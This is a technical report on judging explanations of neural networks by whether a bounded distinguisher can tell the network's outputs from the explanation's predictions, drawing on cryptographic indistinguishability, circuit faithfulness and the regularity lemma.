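# Indistinguishability by a bounded distinguisher as a test of explanations of neural networks

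## Background: explanations that make predictions, and what cryptographers mean by indistinguishable

Indistinguishability by a bounded distinguisher is a standard for judging explanations of neural networks. It borrows an exact definition of indistinguishability from cryptographers, who treat two sources of data as equivalent when no efficient test can tell them apart. Under this standard, an explanation of a network is adequate when no test from a stated class can distinguish the behaviour it predicts from the network's actual behaviour. The standard therefore applies only to explanations that make predictions.

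A neural network computes a function. Layers of arithmetic transform an input, such as text converted to numbers, into lists of numbers called internal activations, and the last layer produces an output. For a language model, that output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training sets the network's numerical weights, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. In this report, g is the target network, the trained network whose behaviour someone wants to explain.

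Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a network's mechanism, meaning the internal steps by which it produces its outputs. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. However, an explanation can predict a network's behaviour correctly while describing the wrong mechanism. For example, the review mentions a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform. Someone who explained that network as adding and carrying, as a person might, would still predict its answers correctly.

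### Turning an explanation into a simulator

To compare an explanation with g, someone has to turn the explanation into a simulator h, a runnable predictor that takes the network's inputs and produces outputs of the same kind. How much work this takes depends on the form of the explanation.

Explanations of language models often take the form of a circuit, a subnetwork said to carry out some task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, the two kinds of processing block in a transformer. The edges show which block's output feeds which other block. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 32,491 edges. A circuit keeps a few of them, enough to connect the input to the output.

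To run a circuit, researchers leave the whole network in place and ablate the edges outside the circuit, overwriting their signals so that they carry nothing specific to the current input. In a subject–verb agreement task, for example, the model should favour "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after the corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet". Hanna and colleagues run the model on both sentences, then run it on the plural sentence again. In this last run, each edge in the circuit passes on whatever its source node is currently computing, while each edge outside the circuit passes on the value from the singular sentence. If the model still favours "are" about as strongly as before, the circuit suffices for the task. Replacing an internal activation and observing the effect is called an intervention, and replacing it with a value from another input is called activation patching.

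Instead of patching, some researchers ablate by substituting the average activation over a dataset, and others substitute zero. Zeros may lie outside the range of values the network normally produces, and can break it even when the ablated part did not matter. A list of edges therefore does not determine the simulator h by itself. The same circuit gives a different h under each ablation rule, and a good result for one may not carry over to the others. Patching also requires a corrupted partner for every input, and nobody has said what that partner should be for a sentence outside the task's template.

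A surrogate model replaces the network with a simpler function, such as a small decision tree. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) treats an explanation in this way, as a function that approximates the network and that people can interpret. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, and counts a function as interpretable if its complexity is at most a threshold k. Replacement models lie between circuits and surrogates. Researchers train a more readable component to copy what one layer does, then substitute it for that layer in the network.

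*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the term "surrogate" to cover every interpretability method. Its scheme consists of a distribution over the questions the explanation should answer, a class of admissible explanations, and a discrepancy that measures how far the explanation's answers are from the network's. A distinguisher is one way to choose the discrepancy. The paper also warns that several incompatible explanations can have the same error unless the task singles one out. No choice of discrepancy can separate explanations that give the same answers to every question.

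Many explanations are sentences, such as "this part of the network makes the verb agree with the subject". A sentence yields predictions only when a reader, human or language model, uses it to work out what the network will do on a given input. The simulator is then the description and the reader together, which makes it hard to tell how much of its accuracy comes from the description. A competent reader of English would predict "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" with no description at all, so a fair test has to compare the reader's predictions with and without the description. A description may also be too imprecise to predict probabilities, if it implies which verb is most likely but not whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

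### The faithfulness score

For circuits, the usual measure of success is an average. Each task comes with a metric. In subject–verb agreement it is the probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the subject, minus the probability it gives to verbs that do not. Let b be the full network's performance on the clean inputs, b′ its performance on the corrupted inputs, and m the performance on the clean inputs with everything outside the circuit ablated. Hanna and colleagues define the normalised faithfulness score as

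faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full network, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the network running on the wrong sentences. In an invented example where b is 0.60, b′ is −0.50 and m is 0.50, the score is 1.00/1.10, or about 0.91. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance.

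They also had a reason to prefer this score to comparing a new circuit's parts with those of a circuit that earlier researchers had found. Two fast search methods both produced circuits that overlapped heavily with those reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful, so sharing most of the right parts did not guarantee the right behaviour.

However, the score reflects only what the metric measures, so a circuit that got the verbs right but scrambled the probabilities of all other words would score no lower. The score is also an average, so a circuit that overshoots on half the sentences and undershoots by the same amount on the other half can score a perfect 1.

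### Encryption, randomness and simulation

Cryptographers developed the idea of indistinguishability while studying secrecy. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali wanted encryption that would hide every partial fact about a message, down to a single bit. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), they measured a leak by comparing an adversary's accuracy with that of blind guessing. Suppose a yes-or-no property is true of a fraction p of all messages, where p is at least one half. Always answering "yes" is right with probability p. An adversary who sees the encrypted text has an "ε advantage" if they are right with probability greater than p + ε.

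*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) describes a test that uses two programs of limited size. The message-finder searches for two messages whose encryptions might look different. The line-tapper receives an encryption of one of them and outputs 0 or 1. It distinguishes the messages if its probability of outputting 1 differs noticeably depending on which message was encrypted. Ordinary deterministic encryption fails this test because the line-tapper can encrypt both messages itself and compare the results. The paper's scheme flips coins while encrypting, so every message has many possible encryptions.

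A theorem made the definition valuable. If no efficient message-finder can find a distinguishable pair of messages, then no efficient eavesdropper can learn anything about a message from its encryption that they could not have guessed without it. The proof is by contradiction, since an eavesdropper who could learn such a fact could be used to find two distinguishable messages. A test with a one-bit answer therefore covers every leak that an efficient adversary could exploit.

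According to Goldreich's *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (1990), Andrew Yao gave the notion its general form in the same year, 1982. Yao was concerned with randomness, and in particular with pseudorandom generators, which are efficient deterministic programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string. Classical checks on such strings looked for particular flaws, such as too many zeros. Yao's statistical test is any efficient program that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. A generator is good if every such program, including those nobody has thought of yet, outputs 1 about equally often on the generator's strings and on truly random ones. A theorem that goes under Yao's name simplifies this requirement. It states that a generator passes all efficient tests exactly when no efficient program can predict the next bit of its output from the bits before it noticeably better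 than a coin flip.

A tester can simply read a string, but it can query a function, such as a neural network, on inputs it chooses. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) extended the theory to functions. The tester in that paper never sees the function written out. It receives only the values at the inputs it chooses, and finally outputs 0 or 1. A family of functions is pseudorandom if no efficient tester of this kind behaves noticeably differently when it queries a member of the family than when it queries a truly random function.

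Such families are remarkable because their functions have short descriptions. Writing down a random function from 64-bit strings to 64-bit strings takes more than 10²¹ bits, whereas a pseudorandom one needs only a 64-bit secret. The construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. The secret is the first seed. For each bit of the input, the construction runs the generator, keeps the left half of the output if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, and uses that half as the next seed. The last half kept is the function's value. Goldreich and colleagues proved that any efficient tester able to tell the function from a random one could also be used to tell the generator's output from random bits. They derived the generator from the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

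The comparison between a real process and a simulated one comes from work on proofs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, asked how a prover could convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their test uses a record of everything the verifier sees during the exchange. If an efficient program could have produced a matching record without the prover, the verifier has learned nothing from the prover except that the statement is true.

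One of their examples uses square numbers in arithmetic modulo x, which works with remainders after division by x. A prover wants to show that a number y is not a square modulo x. The verifier secretly flips a coin, picks a random z, and sends z² for heads or z²y for tails. If y is not a square, z² is a square and z²y is not, so a sufficiently powerful prover can name the coin flip every time. If y is a square, both messages look the same, and the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim therefore passes all n rounds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

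Someone without the prover's rare ability to recognise squares modulo x can still forge the record of such a conversation. The forger flips the coin, computes the message, and writes down the coin's result as the prover's answer. The forged records have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. But this only works if the verifier follows the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a verifier who sends the number 42 instead. The forger then has no coin flip to copy, and no one knew an efficient way to work out whether 42 is a square modulo x. They therefore built a different protocol for this problem, and their definition requires that a simulation exist for every efficient verifier, including those that cheat. In explanations of networks, h plays the forger's role. Whether h passes the test depends on which questions the tester may ask, and even if it passes, it may work quite differently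 from g.

### Identical, close and computationally indistinguishable

The same 1989 paper provides terms for how similar two distributions are. A "judge" receives a sample from one of them and outputs 0 or 1. If the distributions are identical, the output gives no information about which one the sample came from, however much data the judge has and however long it computes.

Two distributions are statistically close if a judge with unlimited computation but a limited sample can hardly do better than chance at telling them apart. The total variation distance measures this closeness on one sample. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each possible outcome. It equals the largest advantage any judge can have on one sample, where advantage means the absolute difference between the judge's probabilities of announcing 1 under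 the two distributions. No formula this simple is available for efficient judges, and *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (2024) describes their case as "more involved and less understood".

Computational indistinguishability limits the judge's computing power as well as the sample. Identical distributions are always statistically close, and statistically close distributions are always computationally indistinguishable. But if pseudorandom generators exist, computationally indistinguishable distributions need not be statistically close. For example, a generator that turns 100-bit seeds into 200-bit strings can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. A judge with unlimited time could try every seed, announce 1 whenever some seed yields the given string, and almost never be wrong. The generator's output and the uniform distribution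 on 200-bit strings are therefore about as far apart as distributions can be, yet if the generator is good, no efficient test can separate them. Goldreich proved that pairs of distributions that are easy to sample from, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do.

Most of these definitions concern whole families of distributions and describe what happens as a length parameter grows. A single trained network has no such parameter, so a version with a fixed number suits it better. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, a paper on games that use cryptography, state one: random variables X and Y are ε-indistinguishable if every distinguisher D satisfies

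|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest advantage that still counts as indistinguishable. "Every distinguisher" can mean every one in a chosen class.

Psomas and colleagues also show why indistinguishability differs from having similar means. A variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean as one that is 10 or −10 with equal probability, but one sample is enough to tell them apart. Conversely, a variable that is almost always 0 and very rarely 1 is hard to tell from one that is almost always 0 and very rarely −1, although their means have opposite signs. How much the second case matters for a faithfulness score depends on the metric. If the metric is a difference of probabilities, its value v lies between −1 and 1, and a distinguisher can compute v and output 1 with probability (1 + v)/2. Its advantage is then half the gap between the two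 means, so if g and h are ε-indistinguishable to a class that includes this test, their means differ by at most 2ε. Some of the tasks in Hanna and colleagues use differences of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. These differences have no fixed bounds, so a few rare inputs with extreme values can change the mean a lot while hardly helping any distinguisher.

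## The distinguishing game played on an explanation

To apply ε-indistinguishability to an explanation, we need X and Y to be things that the target network and the simulator both produce, usually pairs of an input and an answer to it. Suppose the target network answers yes or no. Let g(x) be the probability that it answers yes to input x, and h(x) the probability that the simulator does. One round of the game has three steps.

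1. A referee draws an input x from a stated distribution.
2. The referee chooses either the target network or the simulator and draws an answer from it, which is yes with probability g(x) or h(x) respectively.
3. The distinguisher D receives the input and the answer, but no information about where the answer came from, and outputs 0 or 1.

Let y be an answer from the target network and y′ an answer from the simulator. The explanation is valid, for a given distinguisher class and tolerance ε, if every D in the class satisfies

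|Pr[D(x, y) = 1] − Pr[D(x, y′) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is D's advantage. A single D in the class with an advantage above ε is enough to refute the explanation.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced a condition of this form to test forecasts of events that can't be repeated. An algorithm may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, but the patient will either survive or not, and nobody can repeat the five years to check the figure. The proposed test is whether outcomes drawn from the algorithm's probabilities look like real ones. In the paper's example, a medical board receives patients' files with either the actual outcomes or outcomes drawn from the predictions, and has to tell which. Nature takes the place of g here. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) uses the same inequality for any function g that assigns probabilities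 to strings of bits, with a simulator h and a class containing every distinguisher up to a given size.

The simulator has to make D output 1 about as often as the target network does, not as often as possible. Suppose D outputs 1 whenever the answer is wrong. If the target network errs on 8% of inputs, the simulator has to err on about 8% as well, and D would have an advantage of 0.08 against a simulator that was always right. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with the tests used in forecasting research, which a good forecaster should pass as often as possible. They give the example of a distinguisher that compares how often two groups of people have a positive outcome. If the rates differ under Nature, the predictor has to reproduce the difference.

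### What a claim of validity has to state

The definition does not specify the input distribution, the output that the distinguisher sees, the distinguisher class, the access its members have, or ε. The claim that an explanation is indistinguishable from the network has no definite meaning until someone specifies all five.

Researchers have already run into this problem with other measures of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that two common criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations of a single prediction in opposite orders. Some of these explanations are rationales, which pick out the words in an input that supposedly mattered. Sufficiency measures how far the model's confidence falls when it receives only those words, and comprehensiveness measures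 how far it falls when they are deleted. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive verdict, then a rationale consisting of "superb" scores well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" still supports the verdict after "superb" is deleted.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. In the game, the input distribution determines which inputs to compare, and the distinguisher determines what to look for in the answers. The game combines the results by averaging over inputs for each distinguisher and then taking the largest advantage in the class.

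Naming a task does not specify the input distribution in enough detail. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. A simulator built from a circuit in one group could therefore pass on that group's templates and fail on the other's, although both groups test subject–verb agreement.

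For a language model, the output might be the next token or a longer passage. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it. A distinguisher that looks at four or more tokens together can easily tell the trigram model's text from grammatical writing. Similarly, if an explanation predicts each next token tolerably well but leaves out whatever keeps a paragraph on its subject, a distinguisher that looks at longer passages could easily tell its text from the language model's.

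The class determines which tests count, and access covers anything else a test may use, such as the ability to run the network on inputs it chooses.

The tolerance applies to one answer, but people usually look at many. Dwork and colleagues bound the effect with a standard argument from cryptography. The argument starts with m pairs whose answers all come from the real source and replaces those answers one at a time with simulated ones. The total change in the distinguisher's behaviour is the sum of the changes from each replacement, so at least one replacement contributes at least 1/m of the total. A distinguisher that receives only one pair can exploit that replacement by producing the other m − 1 pairs itself, if it has the access needed. An advantage of at most ε on one pair therefore implies an advantage of at most mε on m pairs. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 for someone who reads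 20 answers, and by 100 answers it reaches 1, the largest advantage possible.

### An example with two types of input

Suppose half of all inputs are of type A and half of type B. The target network answers yes with probability 0.9 on type A and 0.5 on type B. The explanation is "yes with probability 0.7" for every input. Three distinguishers give the following results.

| The distinguisher outputs 1 when | Probability with the network | Probability with the simulator | Advantage |
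|---|---|---|---|
| the answer is yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| the input is A and the answer is yes | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| the input is A and the answer is yes, or the input is B and the answer is no | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A distinguisher that sees only the answer has no advantage, because the network answers yes 70% of the time overall (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5), and so does the simulator. The distinguisher in the last row also uses the input. It outputs 1 with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.70 for the network and ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.50 for the simulator, so its advantage is 0.20. No distinguisher that sees one pair can do better, however long it computes, because 0.20 is also the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs.

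The explanation is therefore valid at any tolerance for the class of tests that look only at the answer. For a class that includes the last test, it is valid only if ε is at least 0.20. The distinguisher's advantage grows quickly with more data. Given 100 pairs, a distinguisher can count how many fit the pattern in the last row. The expected count is about 70 for the network and about 50 for the simulator. If the distinguisher outputs 1 when the count is 60 or more, its advantage is about 0.96.

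The result changes again if the referee shows the probability itself instead of an answer drawn from it. The network's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 and the simulator's is always 0.7, so a distinguisher that looks for 0.7 has an advantage of 1. Dwork and colleagues considered a related game, which they call prediction indistinguishability, and showed that very simple distinguishers already force the predictor to be statistically close to the truth. They set it aside partly because nobody can observe Nature's probabilities, but researchers can often read a neural network's probabilities directly. However, a simulator that gave 0.8999 where the network gave 0.9 would fail this stricter game just as badly, even though the error is harmless. Drawing answers from the probabilities avoids this, because a small difference in probability then produces only a small advantage.

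Measuring the accuracy of a reader's guesses would not reveal the fault in this explanation. Some researchers judge explanations by simulatability, meaning how well they help a person or a language model predict a network's outputs. *ConSim* (2025) describes a typical procedure, in which the reader gets a description of the task, an explanation and some examples, and then predicts the network's outputs on new inputs. The score is the fraction of correct guesses. In the example, a reader who believes "yes with probability 0.7" will always guess yes and be right 70% of the time. A reader who knows the exact probabilities will guess yes on type A and be right 90% of the time there, but will be right only 50% of the time on type B, so a perfect explanation also scores 70% overall.

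The crude explanation is also calibrated, a property that statisticians value. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that perfect calibration is a form of indistinguishability in which the distinguisher sees the forecast and the outcome but not the rest of the input. They also point out that a forecaster who always announces the long-run average is perfectly calibrated, and "yes with probability 0.7" is such a forecast. A distinguisher needs to know the type of input to tell it apart from the network.

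### Pointwise, distributional and average-score agreement

The example separates three kinds of agreement that are easy to confuse. Pointwise agreement means that h(x) is close to g(x) on individual inputs. One measure of it is the average gap, E|g(x) − h(x)|, and in the example the gap is 0.2 on every input. Distributional agreement means that no member of a distinguisher class can tell the pairs (x, y) from the pairs (x, y′). Average-score agreement means only that some chosen metric has the same mean for both, as the frequency of yes does here.

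Pointwise agreement implies distributional agreement for any class of distinguishers, because no distinguisher's advantage on one pair can exceed the average gap. Distributional agreement implies average-score agreement if the metric is bounded and the class contains a test that computes it. Neither converse holds. The two types of input show that average scores can be equal without distributional agreement.

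Dwork and colleagues show how distributional agreement can hold without pointwise agreement. In their example, Nature gives half of all individuals an outcome of 1 with certainty and the other half an outcome of 0, and no efficient procedure can guess which half someone belongs to. A predictor that gives everyone a probability of ½ is then wrong by ½ about every individual, yet no efficient distinguisher of this kind can tell its outcomes from Nature's. In the analogous case for networks, g would follow a fixed rule that was too hard for any distinguisher in the class to compute, and "it flips a coin" would be a valid explanation.

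Only a larger class of distinguishers can close that gap. Suppose that for every set of inputs S, the class contains a distinguisher that outputs 1 exactly when the input is in S and the answer is yes. Then one distinguisher covers exactly the inputs where g exceeds h, and another covers those where h exceeds g. Their advantages are each at most ε and add up to the average pointwise difference between g and h, so that difference is at most 2ε. But most sets of inputs have no short description, and no efficient program could compute membership in them. A class limited to efficient distinguishers therefore can't guarantee pointwise agreement in general.

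A surrogate can also agree with a model on most individual labels and still produce a different distribution of labels. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a simulation of changing opinions that replaced a large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with much cheaper surrogates. Versions of one surrogate had similar F1 scores, which measure how well its labels match Gemini's case by case, but their distributional gaps from Gemini differed several-fold. For example, two surrogates might each mislabel 10% of cases. If one makes equally many errors in each direction, its overall frequency of opinion changes is right, but if the other errs only towards "changed", its frequency is ten percentage points too high. The researchers therefore selected a surrogate partly by its "change-rate gap", the difference between the surrogate's and Gemini's fractions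 of interactions in which someone changed their mind. This gap equals the advantage of a distinguisher that outputs 1 when it sees a change.

Wu and colleagues examined circuits whose faithfulness scores were good on average but varied enormously between sentences. They conclude that most of this variation is harmless, because the score divides by the size of the full network's response and can become extreme on sentences where that response is small. A distinguisher's advantage is a difference between probabilities and involves no such division, so these sentences cannot dominate it.

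*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a more serious problem. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs of circuits it compared, depending on the automated search method used to find them, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better faithfulness score. The paper attributes this to the ablation, which changes the signals that the remaining parts of the circuit receive. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that the researchers had chosen for the test. Replacing the score with a distinguisher would not fix the problem, because if ablation has distorted h, the distinguisher would be testing the distorted version.

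### The argument from bounded users

The main reason to accept a limited class of tests is that everyone who uses an explanation is limited too. An engineer, an auditor or an automated monitor has limited time and follows some procedure. Suppose the procedure takes an input and a predicted answer and returns a verdict, such as "send this to a person" or "let it through". If the verdicts are written as 1 and 0, the procedure is a distinguisher. If the class includes this procedure, whatever its method, the rate at which it returns each verdict differs by at most ε between the simulator's answers and the network's. For example, with ε = 0.01, an auditor who finds that 3% of the simulator's answers need attention would find that between 2% and 4% of the network's do.

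*Defensive Generation* (2026) puts the idea more strongly, stating that if no computational process can tell a model's data from Nature's, the model "effectively is" the process that generates the data. That conclusion is too strong when the test uses only a restricted class of distinguishers. The model can then substitute for the process only for certain purposes, which are defined by the class.

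The argument also applies to decisions, which usually involve losses. Suppose the network handles routine requests, and a manager has to choose which ones a person should review. A review has a loss of 0.4, an unreviewed "no" has a loss of 1, and an unreviewed "yes" has no loss. A manager who believes "yes with probability 0.7" expects an average loss of 0.3 per unreviewed request, and so orders no reviews. The actual average is also 0.3, because the explanation is calibrated. But reviewing only type B would give a loss of 0.1 on type A and 0.4 on type B, or 0.25 on average. The manager can't learn of this lower loss from the explanation, because the simulator predicts an average loss of 0.35 for that policy.

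*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) discusses loss outcome indistinguishability, a version of the criterion that detects such errors. For any alternative rule for choosing an action, such as "review type B", the distinguisher computes the loss from following that rule minus the loss from the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. The stated probabilities are correct by construction on the simulator's answers, so the average difference there cannot be negative. If the average shifts by at most ε when the network's answers replace the simulator's, it cannot fall below −ε. Someone who trusts the explanation then has an average loss at most ε higher than someone who follows the alternative rule. In the manager's case, the average difference is +0.05 on the simulator's answers and −0.05 on the network's, so the explanation fails unless ε is at least 0.10.

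The paper proves that this kind of indistinguishability is equivalent in power to calibration combined with multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that predictions are correct on average for every group in a chosen collection. "Yes with probability 0.7" is calibrated but wrong by 0.2 for each type, so the manager's protection depends on whether the class includes tests that can recognise type B.

The guarantee doesn't cover uses outside the class. A use can fall outside the class because the user has more computing power than any distinguisher in it, or because the user sees information that the distinguishers don't. For example, if the tests in the class look only at answers, a manager who can also see the type of request is outside it and can notice the difference without extra computing power.

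The guarantee also applies to only one distribution of inputs. Suppose type B grows from half of all inputs to 90%, while the network, the explanation and the class stay the same. The network now answers yes 54% of the time, while the simulator still answers yes 70% of the time, so even the weakest test, which looks only at the answer, has an advantage of 0.16. Small groups are a problem even when the distribution stays fixed. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a particular medical history. If such patients make up 1% of the data, errors on them can add at most 0.01 to any advantage, even if every prediction for them is wrong.

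A user may also have information or access that the distinguishers lacked. Dwork and colleagues observe that a predictor may be indistinguishable from Nature given one description of each individual but distinguishable given a fuller one. For a network, the missing information might be the earlier part of a conversation. Someone who wants to edit the network's internal activations is asking about behaviour that the pairs (x, y) do not include.

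These limits make it hard to choose a class of distinguishers. The class of all efficient programs would cover nearly any realistic user, but nobody can run every program in it. A short list of tests is easy to run but protects only people whose decisions resemble the tests. One compromise is to train a neural network as the distinguisher. Physicists did this in *Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC* (2026) to test a learned surrogate that adjusts the weights of simulated events so that a shifted sample should match a standard one. They trained a classifier with four hidden layers to tell the samples apart. It detected the difference before the adjustment, so it was capable of finding one. After the adjustment, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random event from one sample above a random event from the other, moved to 0.5, the value for guessing. They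 also shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see how far the AUC would stray from 0.5 by chance. Even so, a larger or differently built classifier might still tell the samples apart.

The argument covers people who use an explanation for its predictions, but there are other reasons to want one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that every network has a "straightforward explanation", a full record of its computation on the input. Used as a simulator, that record gives exactly the network's answer, so no distinguisher has any advantage against it. But it is far too long to help anyone understand the network. A test for good explanations therefore has to require brevity or readability as well as validity in the game's sense.

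### How close published work comes

No published work seems to define a valid explanation of a neural network this way. The definition comes from cryptography by way of Dwork and colleagues, with the target network replacing Nature and the simulator replacing the predictor. Dwork and Tankala's inequality has the right mathematical form, since the functions g it covers include networks with yes-or-no answers, but their subject is complexity theory. They continue that work in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026), which includes simulators that fool distinguishers larger than themselves.

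The closest wording in interpretability comes from a criticism of how researchers use replacement models, which stand in for parts of a network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that researchers accept a replacement model because it is indistinguishable from the original on a chosen measure, and then treat it as a description of the original. In their view, matching behaviour supports a conclusion about the network only if behaviour can distinguish that conclusion from the alternatives. They do not specify a class of tests or a tolerance.

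Simulatability also turns an explanation into predictions, but scores them by accuracy. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) stresses that the choice of reader changes what the score measures. Anyone who claims that an explanation in words is valid therefore also has to specify its reader.

For language models, Cao and Vempala give the most complete definition. Their distinguisher takes as input a text up to some point and the next k tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its outputs on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all starting points in a document. They observe that many existing evaluations of language models have this form, since a check for correctness or logical coherence takes a limited stretch of text and returns a verdict. However, they compare a language model with the distribution of its training documents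 and do not consider explanations.

Their definition would still work with the target network as the source of the documents and the simulator as the model. So would a bound that they derive. Let n be the length of a document and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulator's distribution over whole documents from the network's, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. Then every distinguisher of this kind has

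advantage ≤ √(k × KL / 2n).

For documents of 1,000 tokens, windows of 10 tokens and a divergence of 1, the bound is about 0.07. It holds for distinguishers of any size, so researchers who can estimate the divergence don't need to search for the best test. However, the bound can't show that a simulator fails the test, because a simulator with a large divergence may still fool every efficient distinguisher.

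*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) turns outcome indistinguishability into a statistical procedure for classifiers with two or more possible labels. The procedure requires no knowledge of the classifier's workings or training, and gives a confidence interval for the difference between the classifier's labels and the true ones. It also compares a model with the world, so to test an explanation, researchers would replace the true labels with the target network's labels.

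Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have used efficient distinguishing to compare mechanisms inside a network. They ask whether a network could contain two quite different mechanisms that no tractable procedure can tell apart. For example, a sensor might report that all is well because it is true, or because someone has tampered with the sensor. The game in this section instead compares the network's answers with an explanation's.

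## How much computing power the distinguisher gets

The argument from bounded users applies to a user only if the class of distinguishers includes the procedure that the user follows, so whoever designs the test has to decide how much computation a distinguisher may use. Cryptographers usually allow polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

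Polynomial time limits how fast a test's running time grows with the input length n, but a trained network doesn't grow. If prompts are 1,000 tokens long at 16 bits per token, n is 16,000. A test that takes n² steps then needs about 256 million steps, and one that takes n¹⁰ needs about 10⁴². Both run in polynomial time, but nobody could run the second. Even a table of the network's answers to all 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts has a fixed size, which counts as a constant at a single input length, so the polynomial-time limit excludes no test of one fixed network.

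Cryptographers also rely on a secret drawn at random. The pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues look random to a tester who doesn't know the secret. But for any particular secret, a short program with that secret built in can compute the function and check whether the answers match. A trained network resembles a function whose secret is already fixed, because nobody redraws its weights before each test. A class of all programs up to some size may therefore include programs that contain the network's weights.

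Even theorems about polynomial time involve definite sizes when written out in full. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, point out that informal statements of such results hide the order of the quantifiers. For every polynomial p(n), there is a simulator that fools tests of size p(n) up to an advantage of 1/p(n). The simulator can depend on p, so no single one has to fool every polynomial-size test. For one network, two numbers can replace the polynomials: a size bound s, the largest number of elementary operations a distinguisher may contain, and the tolerance ε.

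The sizes of g and h are useful reference points for choosing s. A distinguisher larger than h can contain a copy of h and compute what the explanation predicts for each input. A distinguisher somewhat larger than g and h together can contain both. It can then output 1 if g(x) is above h(x) and the answer is yes, or if g(x) is not above h(x) and the answer is no. Its advantage is the average pointwise gap, E|g(x) − h(x)|. This is the largest advantage possible on a single pair, so a larger distinguisher does no better, and indistinguishability at that size or above is the same as pointwise agreement on average.

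### The regularity lemma

For tests of limited size, a simulator that passes always exists. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a general theorem that has the following special case:

For every function g from n-bit inputs to probabilities, every size s and every tolerance ε, there is a simulator h of size O(s/ε²) that no distinguisher of size at most s can tell apart from g with an advantage greater than ε.

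O(s/ε²) means at most some constant multiple of s/ε². The bound does not depend on the size of g. The theorem holds for any distribution over any finite set of inputs and for any family of tests.

Complexity theorists call this the regularity lemma, after a theorem of Szemerédi about graphs. He proved that the vertices of any large, dense graph can be split into a small number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look random. Someone who knows only the density of edges between each pair of parts can then estimate how many edges run between any two large sets of vertices. In the version for functions, g replaces the graph and h replaces the table of densities.

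The proof builds h by repeated correction. The first step is to turn a distinguisher D, which reads an input and an answer, into a function of the input alone:

f(x) = D(x, yes) − D(x, no).

This function f is 1 where D outputs 1 only for a yes, −1 where D outputs 1 only for a no, and 0 where the answer doesn't change D's output. D's advantage is the absolute value of E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))], the correlation between f and the simulator's error. If the correlation is negative, replacing f with −f makes it positive, so the proof allows both as tests.

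Now start with any h, such as the constant ½, and choose a threshold δ. Whenever some test f has a correlation of at least δ with g − h, replace h with h + δf. The mean squared error changes as follows:

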